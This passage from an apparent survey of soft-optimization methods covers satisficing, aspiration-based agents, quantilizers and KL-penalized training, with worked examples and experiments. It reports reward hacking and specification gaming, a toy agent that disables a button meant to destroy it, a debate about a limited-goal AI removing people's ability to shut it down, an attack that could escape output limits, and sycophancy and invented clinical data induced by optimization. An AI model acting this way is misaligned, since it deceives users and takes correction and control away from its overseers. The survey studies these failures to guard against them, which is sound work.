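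Choosing the lowest acceptable score keeps the van out of the market in this example because all the errors are among the highest-scoring routes. It would fail if an error raised a terrible route's score just above the threshold. It can also require deliberate sabotage. If an agent must paint a car with a probability as close as possible to 0.95, and its method works 99.9 percent of the time, it would have to make the job fail more often.

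### Satisficing in ethics

Moral philosophers have argued over the same feature. Under consequentialism, the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are, and in the standard form people must always do what brings about the best results. Many find that too demanding. In 1984 Michael Slote suggested that an act can be right if its results are good enough, even when the agent could have done better. He imagined a hotel manager who finds a stranded family late one evening and gives them a free room. The manager takes the first suitable room on the list instead of looking for the best one available. Most people would say that the manager has acted well.

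Slote's manager is like Simon's house seller, because looking for a better room takes time. But Slote also defended people who turn down a better option they already know about. In the same exchange, Philip Pettit objected that such a person may have a reason to take the adequate option, but has no reason to take it over the better one. This objection applies to a planner that has scored every route, but not to Simon's seller.

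Ben Bradley made a harsher version of this objection in 2006. He argued that satisficing lets a person prevent a better outcome for no reason, provided that what remains passes the threshold. Suppose the manager has already given the family the key to the best room. On a simple satisficing view, the manager may then move them to a worse room on a whim because it is still adequate, which few people would accept.

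In 2019, Richard Yetter Chappell replied by moving the threshold from the results to the agent's effort. On his view, people must do at least as well as they could with a reasonable amount of willpower. They may stop short of the best outcome if reaching it would be too hard. Moving the family to a worse room is still wrong, because leaving them where they are takes no willpower.

The reply defends satisficing by requiring that a worse result save the agent something, such as willpower. A planner has no willpower to save, but its designers can still require a lower-scoring route to have some benefit. The route may reduce the time spent scoring, or avoid the part of the range where the designers distrust the score. If it does neither, theparcels arrive later without any benefit in return.

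### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project that tries to build the missing rule into agents from the start by having them aim for a target range instead of as much as possible. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call this range an aspiration in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. An aspiration can cover several quantities at once. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each becomes the set of all combinations of apples, oranges and spending that satisfy it.

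Unlike a threshold, a range also has an upper limit. Six thousand apples would satisfy an agent that wants at least three, but not one that wants between 2.5 and 3.5 on average.

Most tasks take several steps, so the agent needs a way to carry its aspiration from one step to the next. Suppose it starts at home and can walk or take a bus to a market. Walking always gets it there in time, but the bus arrives before closing only two times in three, and otherwise the agent returns home with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Before acting, the agent works backwards to find the lowest and highest average number of apples that each choice allows. Once at the market, it can average anything from 3 to 6 by choosing randomly between the two purchases. Taking the bus allows two-thirds of that, or 2 to 4.

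The aspiration of 2.5 to 3.5 apples fits inside the bus's range, so the agent may take the bus. The aspiration's midpoint, 3, is halfway along that range. If the bus arrives, the agent therefore aims for the midpoint of the market's range, 4.5, and keeps the same width, so its new aspiration is 4 to 5. If the bus doesn't arrive, the only possible result is zero, so the aspiration becomes zero. Weighted by probability, the two cases average between 2.67 and 3.33 apples, which is inside the original aspiration.

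At the market no single purchase gives 4 to 5 apples, so the agent chooses randomly between purchases. It first picks a purchase freely, say one pack, then gives the opposite choice, two packs, just enough probability to bring the average into range. It buys one pack two times in three and two packs one time in three, which averages 4 apples. Over the whole trip the average is 2.67.

Dima and colleagues proved that this procedure always keeps the expected totals inside the aspiration, as long as the aspiration is achievable and the agent's model of how the world responds is correct. With several quantities, the ranges become many-sided shapes that take a lot of computation to handle exactly. The algorithm therefore works inside a simpler shape (a triangle for two quantities), and the guarantee still holds. The corners of this shape are the average results of a few fixed ways of behaving.

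However, this guarantee is only about averages. The apple buyer brings back three apples on fewer than half of its trips. It brings back none on a third of them and six on two in nine. On a larger scale, this could be disastrous. An agent told to return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the target on average by choosing at random, with the right odds, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. An agent that aims for an average of one pink car could choose a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a million of them.

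The designers can close some of these gaps by using probabilities as the quantities. An aspiration might require at least a 95 percent chance that the chosen car turns pink and at most a 1 percent chance that anything else does. This method works for every bad outcome someone thinks to list.

The procedure also does not limit the search in Simon's sense. With a single quantity, the agent finds its range by computing what a maximizer and a minimizer would each achieve. It does not aim to imitate either, but it has still worked out both extreme policies. An error in the model that inflates the maximizer's result will also distort the range the agent uses to guide its choices.

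### Using the freedom that remains

Usually, many more plans satisfy an aspiration than maximize a score. Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to improve safety, by adding criteria for choosing among the options left open to the agent at each step. These criteria are a tie-breaking rule of the kind Armstrong found missing.

One proposed criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. If the agent has ten decisions left, each between two actions with different and certain results, it could bring about 1,024 different futures, so its disordering potential is 10 bits. An agent that prefers low values will avoid positions from which a malfunction could do a lot of damage. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks.

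The researchers advise against strictly minimizing any of these criteria, because a flawed safety measure is as easy to over-optimize as a flawed score. They suggest choosing actions at random, with safer actions more likely to be chosen. They also regard random choice among adequate actions as a safety measure in itself.

Good criteria are hard to write. In one of the project's toy problems, the agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can gain or lose at most six a day. To discourage extreme actions, the researchers first had the agent keep its remaining target away from the limits of what it could still achieve. It harvested the maximum of six on each of the first two days. When they instead had it keep each day's harvest away from the limits, it did nothing for four days, picked two apples on the fifth and had to pick six on each of the last two. Both criteria were applied only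 one step ahead. Disordering potential takes the whole future into account, but its value depends on the agent's model of that future.

### Modest goals and human control

A reader of the project's work objected that maximization was the wrong problem to target, because an AI with a limited goal could come into equally deadly conflict with people. Suppose an AI wants only a few trillion paperclips. People who learn of this will want to shut it down, and the surest way for it to finish may be to remove their ability to interfere.

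A threshold softens the conflict over shutdown in some cases, because the agent no longer needs the surest plan. If there is a 10 percent chance that people will switch the AI off, every plan that leaves the switch alone succeeds at most 90 percent of the time. An agent that needs an 85 percent chance of success can accept such a plan, but one that needs 95 percent must make a shutdown less likely. Asking for only a modest number of paperclips therefore does not help if the required certainty is high, and it is likely to be high because people tend to want reliable machines.

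The project's reply was that such conflicts start with the task. A well-designed system should refuse to make a trillion paperclips because the task would interfere with what other people want, and for the most powerful systems a human jury might have to approve each plan. The reply described non-maximizing design as a possibly necessary ingredient of safety and not a complete solution. It also conceded that harmful plans may not be rare among the acceptable ones, which is why the project prefers explicit criteria to a purely random pick. (Whether satisficers tend to seek power is the subject of a later section.)

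Heitzig's more recent work gives the agent an objective again. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI should increase people's power to reach whatever goals they might have, without trying to guess what they are. They measure power in bits. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, has 0 bits under the formula's usual setting, because that setting rewards reliability.

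The agent favours actions that raise this measure but never automatically picks the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, explain that any such measure will almost certainly miss subtle aspects of power, which full maximization might then damage. They also analysed a small model in which one person can press a button to pause the agent or another to destroy it. For most settings of the model, the agent leaves the pause button working unless the person would press the buttons too often or depends too heavily on its help. It usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently rather than for a while.

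## Quantilizers: sampling from the top share of a trusted distribution

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the plans in a base distribution by score and samples from the top fraction $q$. Plans in that group keep their relative frequencies from the base distribution. MIRI presented the rule as a formal version of satisficing, but it also specifies how to choose among the acceptable plans, which a satisficer's threshold does not. If the base distribution describes a van driver's habits and the score is speed, a 0.1-quantilizer acts as that driver would on a random day from the fastest tenth.

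### The rule and its guarantee

To apply the rule, start with the highest-scoring plan and go down the ranking, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches $q$. Every plan passed on the way becomes $1/q$ times as likely as it was. The plan at which the total reaches $q$ gets whatever probability remains, and lower plans get none. If $H(x)$ is the total base probability of the plans ranked above $x$, the quantilizer carries out $x$ with probability

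$$P(x)=\frac{\min\{Q(x),\ \max(0,\ q-H(x))\}}{q}.$$

Suppose drivers choose among five routes, and the map wrongly makes the one through the pedestrian market look fastest.

| Route, fastest prediction first | Base distribution | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market street | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Riverside | 3.5% | 35% | 50% |
| Ring road | 16% | 60% | 0% |
| High street | 50% | 0% | 0% |
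| Old town | 30% | 0% | 0% |

With $q=1$, the planner imitates the drivers. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, the rule approaches argmax over the plans that the base distribution can produce.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. The numerator in the formula never exceeds $Q(x)$, which gives the first line. The second follows for any hidden cost $c(x)\ge 0$, meaning harm that the score fails to count:

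$$P(x)\le \frac{Q(x)}{q},$$

$$\sum_x P(x)\,c(x)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x).$$

So a 0.1-quantilizer's average hidden harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. If the drivers' own routes cause an average of 2 points of hidden harm a day, the limits are 20 and 200 points. These limits hold even if the designers don't know which routes cause the harm. In the table, the market street's share rises by exactly these factors, so the harm reaches the limit if that route causes all of it.

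A planner can quantilize without listing every plan. It can draw $N$ plans from the base distribution, keep the best $qN$ and pick one of those at random. On average, plan $x$ appears $N\,Q(x)$ times in the batch, and each copy has at most a $1/(qN)$ chance of being picked, so the probability of picking $x$ is still at most $Q(x)/q$. For $q=0.01$, the planner can draw a thousand plans and pick from the best ten. For $q$ of one in a billion, it would need billions of draws. One suggestion for such cases was to let the planner search directly while a second system bets on whether each plan came from the planner or from the base distribution. The planner would then have to avoid plans that the second system could identify as the planner's.

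### Choosing $q$

A smaller $q$ raises the average score and also raises the limit on hidden cost. Suppose the drivers' routes have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, measured in the same points as the hidden cost. The top fraction $q$ then averages $100-50q$. With an average hidden cost of $k$ in the base distribution, the quantilizer's average true value is at least

$$100-50q-\frac{k}{q}.$$

| $q$ | Average score | Hidden cost at most, for $k=2$ | Guaranteed true value |
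|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 200 | −100.5 |

The guarantee is best at $q=\sqrt{k/50}$, which is 0.2 here. Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth adds only 4.5 points of score and allows 180 more points of hidden cost. If the drivers' routes had an average hidden cost of 50 points or more, imitation would have the best guarantee, but that guarantee would be zero or less. Taylor also considered a planner that has the option of doing nothing, which should act only if its best guarantee is higher than the value of doing nothing.

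### A game against an adversary

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better against this kind of error. The proof works like a game in which the planner first announces the probability that it will carry out each plan. An adversary sees these probabilities and then assigns hidden costs to the plans, keeping the average cost over the base distribution at or below $k$.

The adversary does the most damage by hiding all the harm in the plan whose probability the planner has multiplied by the largest factor, $t$. If that plan has base probability $Q(x)$, its harm can be as large as $k/Q(x)$ without breaking the condition. The planner carries it out with probability $t\,Q(x)$, so the expected harm is $tk$.

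The planner's worst case therefore depends only on its largest multiple. For a given limit $t$ on that multiple, the planner gets the highest average score by raising the highest-scoring plan to $t$ times its base probability, then the next, and so on until no probability is left. The result is a quantilizer with $q=1/t$. Best-of-ten has the same largest multiple as a 0.1-quantilizer, but averages about 91 points instead of 95 in the example with evenly spread scores.

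The game also rules out some compromises that look reasonable, such as rating each plan on both its score and how typical it is, then carrying out the top-rated plan. A planner that does this still puts all its probability on one plan. If that plan's base probability is one in a million, the adversary can make the loss $1{,}000{,}000\,k$. With a continuous range of plans, such as steering angles, each plan has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, pointed out that this problem affects every algorithm that picks a single action by a weighted sum of optimization and imitation.

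Real errors are rarely placed this badly, since the errors in a wrong map don't depend on the planner's probabilities. But a worst-case guarantee holds wherever the errors are.

### Hidden benefits

So far the score has left out only costs. Ordinary actions can also do good that nobody measures, and a planner that departs from them may lose it. Suppose half of the drivers' usual routes bring a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000, perhaps because of small effects on traffic that nobody can trace. The drivers average zero, but if the harmful routes happen to score higher, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 1,000 points every day, even though it at most doubles the probability of any route.

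Taylor's guarantee still holds in this case, but it is useless. Counting costs alone, the drivers average 500 points, so the guarantee only limits the quantilizer's average cost to 1,000. Taylor worried that much of ordinary life might have the same problem, since small actions can have large consequences far in the future. A quantilizer might then keep most of the costs of human behaviour and lose the benefits that offset them.

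Carey worked out which rule has the best guarantee under different assumptions about what the score leaves out. A plan's true value is its score plus a hidden part, which can be positive or negative. Carey assumed that the hidden part averages at least $-k$ over human demonstrations, because a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it by example.

If no plan has a hidden benefit larger than $b$, quantilizing keeps a guarantee. Measure every hidden part downward from $b$. The shortfalls are then all positive, like costs, and average at most $k+b$ over the demonstrations. The quantilizer multiplies that by at most $1/q$, so its hidden part averages at least

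$$b-\frac{k+b}{q}.$$

With $b=0$ this is Taylor's result. Allowing hidden benefits of up to 10 points in the example raises the best $q$ from 0.2 to about 0.49 and lowers the guaranteed value from 80 to 61.

If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not, quantilizing is never the best choice. Suppose no plan's hidden harm exceeds 30 points. Argmax guarantees $100-30=70$. A 0.2-quantilizer guarantees only $90-30=60$, because the adversary can assign the full 30 points of harm to every plan the quantilizer might pick and balance the average with huge benefits on plans it never picks. Either argmax or imitation gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

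If costs and benefits are both unbounded, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any other rule makes some plan more likely than imitation does and another less likely. The adversary can then assign a huge cost to the first and a huge benefit to the second while keeping the demonstrations' average at $-k$.

| What the score can miss (with $k=2$) | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
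|---|---|---|
| Costs of any size, no benefits | Quantilizing, $q=0.2$ | 80 |
| Costs of any size, benefits up to 10 | Quantilizing, $q\approx0.49$ | 61 |
| Costs up to 30, benefits of any size | Argmax | 70 |
| Costs and benefits of any size | Imitation | 48 |

Carey thought the last row was the right model for an AI that acts freely in the world, because its actions could do enormous good or harm. Quantilizing suits narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and people have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations. The task also must not depend on rare benefits that nobody has noticed. Carey considered it an open question whether any really important task meets these conditions.

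### When a higher score requires harm

Stuart Armstrong approached the same question by imagining a chart that plots each plan's score against its hidden cost. In the favourable case, most plans have low scores and low costs, a smaller group has good scores and low costs, and a very small group has the best scores and terrible costs. Quantilizing can work here if the cut-off is in the right place. The planner's choices are mediocre if the cut-off admits too much of the largest group, and all harmful if it admits only the smallest.

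In the unfavourable case, the planner can raise the score only by causing more harm. Suppose the van's score is the number of parcels delivered per hour, and drivers can improve on their usual pace only by throwing parcels over fences. Then the top tenth and the top hundredth of days both consist of parcel-throwing days, and no choice of $q$ below the share of such days avoids them. Armstrong concluded that people in this situation have chosen a terrible score.

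He also considered a different cut-off, which accepts any plan whose score is within a set percentage of the best one. That would exclude the mediocre plans more reliably but be more likely to leave only the harmful ones. If the market route is predicted to finish two hours before any other, a rule that accepts anything within an hour of the best will pick it every time.

As a remedy, Armstrong suggested arranging the task so that a safe plan can score well. For example, an AI that has to make one paperclip could be given steel, a way to melt it and a pair of mechanical arms, with its score capped at one paperclip. If there is one safe way to do the job, there are probably many similar ones for the planner to sample from. People would have to judge in advance that a safe way exists, and Armstrong thought they could do so for a task this simple.

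### Who supplies the base distribution

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it is only as good as the behaviour in that distribution. MIRI gave the example of an AI told to reduce cancer rates, which could succeed by giving people some other fatal illness first. Almost no human researcher would do that. If the base distribution reflects this, a quantilizer will seldom choose the plan, however well it scores.

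Common harmful actions get no such protection. Suppose drivers speed past a school on 5 percent of days, and those are their fastest days. A 0.1-quantilizer then speeds past the school on half of its days, and a 0.05-quantilizer does so every day. The cap allows this twentyfold increase. A base distribution built from human records includes people's bad habits, and the score may favour them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example in which the faulty score overrates a common output, and even a restricted form of selection lowered the true value from 0.3085 to about 0.04.

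Designers could remove the speeding days from the records before training, but they would first have to recognize the problem, and then they could also correct the score. The base distribution is most useful when people avoid something so consistently that nobody thought to mention it.

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The usual answer is a model trained to imitate people, but an imperfect imitation can be useless. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. When it tries to imitate a person filling in the grid, it usually makes mistakes. A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its base distribution is unlikely to solve the puzzle either. A 0.01-quantilizer can make an outcome at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This cap limits rare disasters,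 but it also means that if one imitated attempt in a million is correct, the quantilizer succeeds at most once in 10,000 attempts.

Language models offer another source for the trusted distribution. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggested prompting a model of human writing to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, sampling several answers and returning the best. A single sample would be the model's prediction of what such a person would do, and taking more samples would increase capability but reduce safety somewhat. One risk is that the model writes as someone who wrongly believes they are good. That answer would also fit the prompt, and the sampling would not exclude it.

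### The bounded-output objection

In November 2021 a LessWrong user called itaibn0 argued that quantilizing adds nothing to the older idea of controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs. The user claimed that a $q$-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose plans may be at most $\log_2(1/q)$ bits long, which is ten bits for $q=1/1{,}024$. Researchers at MIRI had already considered the older idea and were not satisfied with it, so itaibn0 considered quantilizers a failure.

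The argument has two halves, each of which ignores a small constant number of bits. If plans are random strings of bits, and any bits after the end of a plan are ignored, about one string in $2^n$ begins with the best plan that an optimizer can write in $n$ bits. A quantilizer that samples from the top $1/2^n$ of these strings will therefore do at least as well as that plan.

The other half uses a fixed list of random plans generated by a short computer program. About one plan in $2^n$ belongs to the top $1/2^n$, so the first such plan probably appears within a small multiple of $2^n$ entries. Its position on the list takes about $n$ bits to write down, so an optimizer with slightly more than $n$ bits of output can specify a plan as good as the quantilizer's.

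A commenter replied that the comparison depends on the base distribution. If a humanoid robot that has to make coffee receives random motor commands, it will almost always lie twitching on the floor, so only an extremely small $q$ would produce any coffee. But if people operate the robot by joystick and succeed about half the time, and a model imitates them, the top quarter of its attempts all produce coffee. The commenter agreed that this 0.25-quantilizer is equivalent to a superintelligent AI that can output only two bits, but those bits only select among imitations of a person with a joystick.

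The user answered that the argument needs only one assumption about the base distribution, that a plan taking $n$ bits to specify makes up about one in $2^n$ of all random plans. This is plausible for random strings, and it would make a dangerous plan with a 20-bit description fairly common, at about one in a million. The same plan could be far rarer among imitations of people, since how often people do something has little to do with the length of its description.

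The comparison of scores may also miss other differences between the two designs. The commenter mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A superintelligent AI confined to two bits of output might use an attack like this to get around the restriction, while a program that imitates people and ranks the results may have no component that would look for one.

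### Experiments

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The early experiments were small. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. One of its examples is a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor.

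Their quantilising agent explores until it has visited every situation, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The researchers assumed that high rewards are common, so that for any threshold $d$, at least a share $1-d$ of situations truly offer that much. If a share $m$ of situations have corrupted rewards, the chance of picking one is at most $m/(1-d)$, and the agent's average true reward is at least

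$$d\left(1-\frac{m}{1-d}\right).$$

The best threshold is $d=1-\sqrt{m}$. If 0.1 percent of situations are corrupted ($m=0.001$), the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximized the observed reward could lose nearly everything.

Few real tasks allow an agent to stay in one good situation. Everitt and colleagues found that the obvious extension, sampling from complete policies (rules for how to act in every situation) with high observed rewards, fails. There may be thousands of ways to walk to the shower, so a random pick among high-scoring policies would usually select one of them. They proposed sampling only among policies that collect their rewards in different places, but described this version as impractical because of the data, memory and computation it needs.

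They tested the simple agent on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and a corrupted tile with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, a standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupted tile. The quantilising agent got similar observed rewards but much higher true rewards.

| Goal tiles | Standard agent, true reward | Quantilising agent, true reward at three thresholds |
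|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

These results are close to what counting the tiles would suggest. With four goal tiles and one corrupted tile, picking randomly among them finds a goal four times in five, for an average reward of 0.72. With one goal tile, the average should be 0.45, and the agent did worse. The formula's threshold of 0.8 had the best result with four goal tiles and the worst with one. Most tiles were empty and had a reward of 0.1, which violates the assumption that high rewards are common.

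Carey added human demonstrations and used three video-game-like tasks, each with a score that differed from the designer's real aim. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the score measured how far to the right it was. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the score was the game's normal one, but the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it can earn points indefinitely.

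Carey had 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. To build each quantilizer, Carey kept the demonstrations with the highest scores and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network trained on all the demonstrations and an optimizer trained to maximize the score.

The optimizer exploited the score in all three tasks. It stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, leaned forward until the robot fell over, and trapped the pinball. The quantilizers had better true results each time. Against plain imitation they did less well. Only in Hopper did a quantilizer clearly win, with $q=0.01$, while larger values of $q$ made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. (The paper's description of its methods gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5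 for $q$, but its chart of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.)

This is almost the reverse of what the theory predicts. Video Pinball was the only task with a guarantee, because the bumper trick could only lower the true value below the score. But the guarantee applies to sampling exactly from the top share of the base distribution, and Carey's networks learned an approximation from limited examples. The top 1 percent contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which may be too few for a network to learn a whole task. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over optimizing a bad score, but give much weaker support for preferring it to imitation.

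Later work has mostly tested related rules. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb's proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, planned to bring quantilizing to larger learning systems. It would keep an agent close to a reference policy and give it no extra credit for total reward above some threshold, which approximates sampling from the reference behaviour that meets the threshold. Kolb noted that in unpredictable environments, an agent that learns from successful past attempts may treat good luck as if it had been under its control, and so take too many risks.

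*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) tested a different way of softening the choice, using models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The planner drew 75 candidate actions and chose among them at random, favouring those with higher scores. Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. The better settings raised that share by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation because no single setting was best on every measure for every type of scoring error.

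### Setting $q$ from the score's reliability

In all these experiments, the researchers chose $q$ or its equivalent by hand. Demski and Garrabrant consider that a serious weakness. Each adjustment seems to improve performance while the risk grows unseen, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) proposed calculating the setting from evidence about the score's accuracy. Designers can compare the score with people's judgments on ordinary plans that were not used to train it. Standard statistical methods then use the results to limit how large the score's average error could be on plans of that kind. Given that limit, the planner picks the sampling rule with the highest guaranteed true value.

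If the limit applies to the average size of the error, the answer is a quantilizer, as Taylor had already shown. In the example with evenly spread scores, an average error of at most 2 points gives $q=0.2$, as before. The planner optimizes harder, with a smaller $q$, only as its score becomes more reliable. An average error of at most 0.5 gives $q=0.1$, and one of at most 0.02 gives $q=0.02$.

Gillen's own version uses more information. The planner has a range of estimates for each plan's true value, and the test measures how much probability those estimates give to the correct answer. The resulting rule is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the top of the ranking, where the estimates are least certain. This helps explain why an ordinary quantilizer keeps the top scorers, even though exploit plans are supposed to be there. Taylor's adversary can hide harm anywhere, so once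 every plan is under the same cap, the planner has no reason to suspect the highest scorers more than the rest. A planner gains from cutting off the top only if it has evidence that errors are worse there.

The statistical limits can be far too cautious. Gillen cites an upper limit of about 16 percent on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits, when the actual rate was about 1.8 percent. In the van example, a limit nine times too high makes $q$ three times larger than necessary, which reduces the planner's useful performance.

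A more dangerous mistake is to miss rare disasters. If one ordinary route in 100,000 goes through the market, a test of 1,000 routes has only a 1 percent chance of including one. If each trip through the market lowers the true value by 100,000 points, these trips add a full point to the average error, and the test would almost certainly miss this. Gillen avoids the problem by assuming that true value lies between fixed limits, so no single plan can be arbitrarily bad. For the van, designers would have to know how bad a route could be and allow for it.

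One commenter objected that the method limits the damage from Goodhart's law without removing it. Gillen agreed that the planner would still slightly favour plans with inflated scores, but expected the effect to stay constant as the score improved, because $q$ adjusts to match. The commenter also doubted that people would keep to the calculated setting, since each small increase in optimization would bring some benefit and little visible harm until it was too late. Gillen hoped that people would be less tempted to change a number derived from evidence than one chosen by hand, though he acknowledged that any limit on capability tempts people to get around it.

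Another commenter questioned how much the optimality result proves, because almost every method of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some imagined adversary. This includes the penalties developers already use to discourage language models from departing from normal behaviour. To choose a method, designers need to know which adversary most resembles the errors in their own score. Gillen accepted this but argued that his version at least starts from a quantity people can measure.

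## Temperature sampling and penalties for leaving normal behaviour

Developers commonly train language models by rewarding high scores and penalizing departures from the model's original behaviour. The best possible result of this training is a softened choice called exponential, or temperature, sampling. It starts from a base distribution and favours high scores, as a quantilizer does, but it sets no fixed limit on how much likelier a plan can become. A rare exploit plan with a high enough score can therefore become the most likely choice.

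### One rule in two forms

Exponential sampling gives each plan the probability

$$P^*(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x Q(x)\,e^{s(x)/T},$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two routes that drivers use equally often, one of which scores a point higher. At a temperature of 1, the planner picks the higher-scoring route 2.7 times as often as the other. At 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and at 10 it is only 1.1.

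Training from human feedback looks quite different. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the original model. The reward plays the part of the score, and the original model supplies the base distribution. With a penalty of weight $T$, and divergence in nats, the quantity to maximize is

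$$J(P)=\sum_x P(x)\,s(x)-T\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that exponential sampling is the solution, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the proof line by line. First, rearrange the definition of $P^*$ to express the score in terms of it:

$$s(x)=T\ln Z+T\ln\frac{P^*(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Substituting this into $J(P)$ cancels the $Q(x)$ terms and leaves

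$$J(P)=T\ln Z-T\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $P$. The divergence in the second term is zero when $P=P^*$ and positive otherwise, so $P^*$ is the only maximizer.

The result can also be read as Bayesian inference, which gives the 2022 paper its title. The original model acts as a prior belief about what a good answer looks like, the reward acts as evidence, and the temperature determines how much the evidence counts. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula describes the model that developers are trying to produce.

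### How big a lead an exploit plan needs

Suppose an exploit plan has a base probability of 1 in 100,000, the temperature is 1 and all other plans have the same score. If the exploit plan leads them by $L$ points, exponential sampling picks it with probability

$$\frac{0.00001\,e^{L}}{0.00001\,e^{L}+0.99999}.$$

| Score lead | Exponential sampling | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.1% |
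| 10 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 11.5 | about 50% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 99.98% | 0.1% |

When the exploit plan leads by 5 points, the two rules are almost equally safe. When it leads by 20, exponential sampling is practically argmax, because its penalty is too small. A planner that always carries out the exploit plan has a divergence of $\ln 100{,}000$, or 11.5 nats, so the penalty takes only 11.5 points off a gain of 20.

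Rarity gives little protection, because the break-even lead, $T\ln(1/Q(x))$, grows only logarithmically as plans become rarer. At $T = 1$, a one-in-100,000 plan needs a lead of 11.5 points, and a one-in-a-billion plan needs 20.7. This is a serious problem for the case for softening, which requires a rule that gives rare plans little more than their usual share. Exponential sampling does so only if scoring errors are small compared with the temperature.

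Designers can raise the temperature. At $T=4$, a lead of 20 points has the same effect as a lead of 5 at $T=1$, but a route that is truly one point better is only 1.3 times as likely as its rival. Designers can also limit the range of scores. If all scores lie within $R$ points of each other, no plan becomes more than $e^{R/T}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. With a range of 4.6 points and a temperature of 1, this cap is about 100, the same as for a 0.01-quantilizer.

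Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, applied the exponential formula exactly in a small test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. On its own, the model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time. Adding a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, at a temperature of 0.25, raised the error rate to 37.7 percent.

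Correcting the judge was hard because the mistakes that mattered were rare. The researchers checked 256 answers drawn from the original model and fixed the judge's score on each. Because 97 percent of these answers were correct, the error rate after optimization was still above 33 percent. The researchers also drew answers that a model might favour after training on the judge or on a modest correction of it. Half of these were wrong, and correcting the judge's scores on 256 of them reduced the error rate to 2.1 percent.

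A second experiment trained a model to write clinical notes for a judge that rewarded recorded vital signs. The original model invented three or more vital signs in 1.6 percent of its notes. After the researchers revised the judge using eight ordinary notes and trained the model against it, the share was 19.8 percent. With eight notes chosen by their method, it was 1.0 percent. Another AI model, not a physician, decided which findings were invented. In both experiments, the improvement came from repairing the score where optimization would exploit it, not from changing the strength of the optimization.

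### Errors with heavy tails

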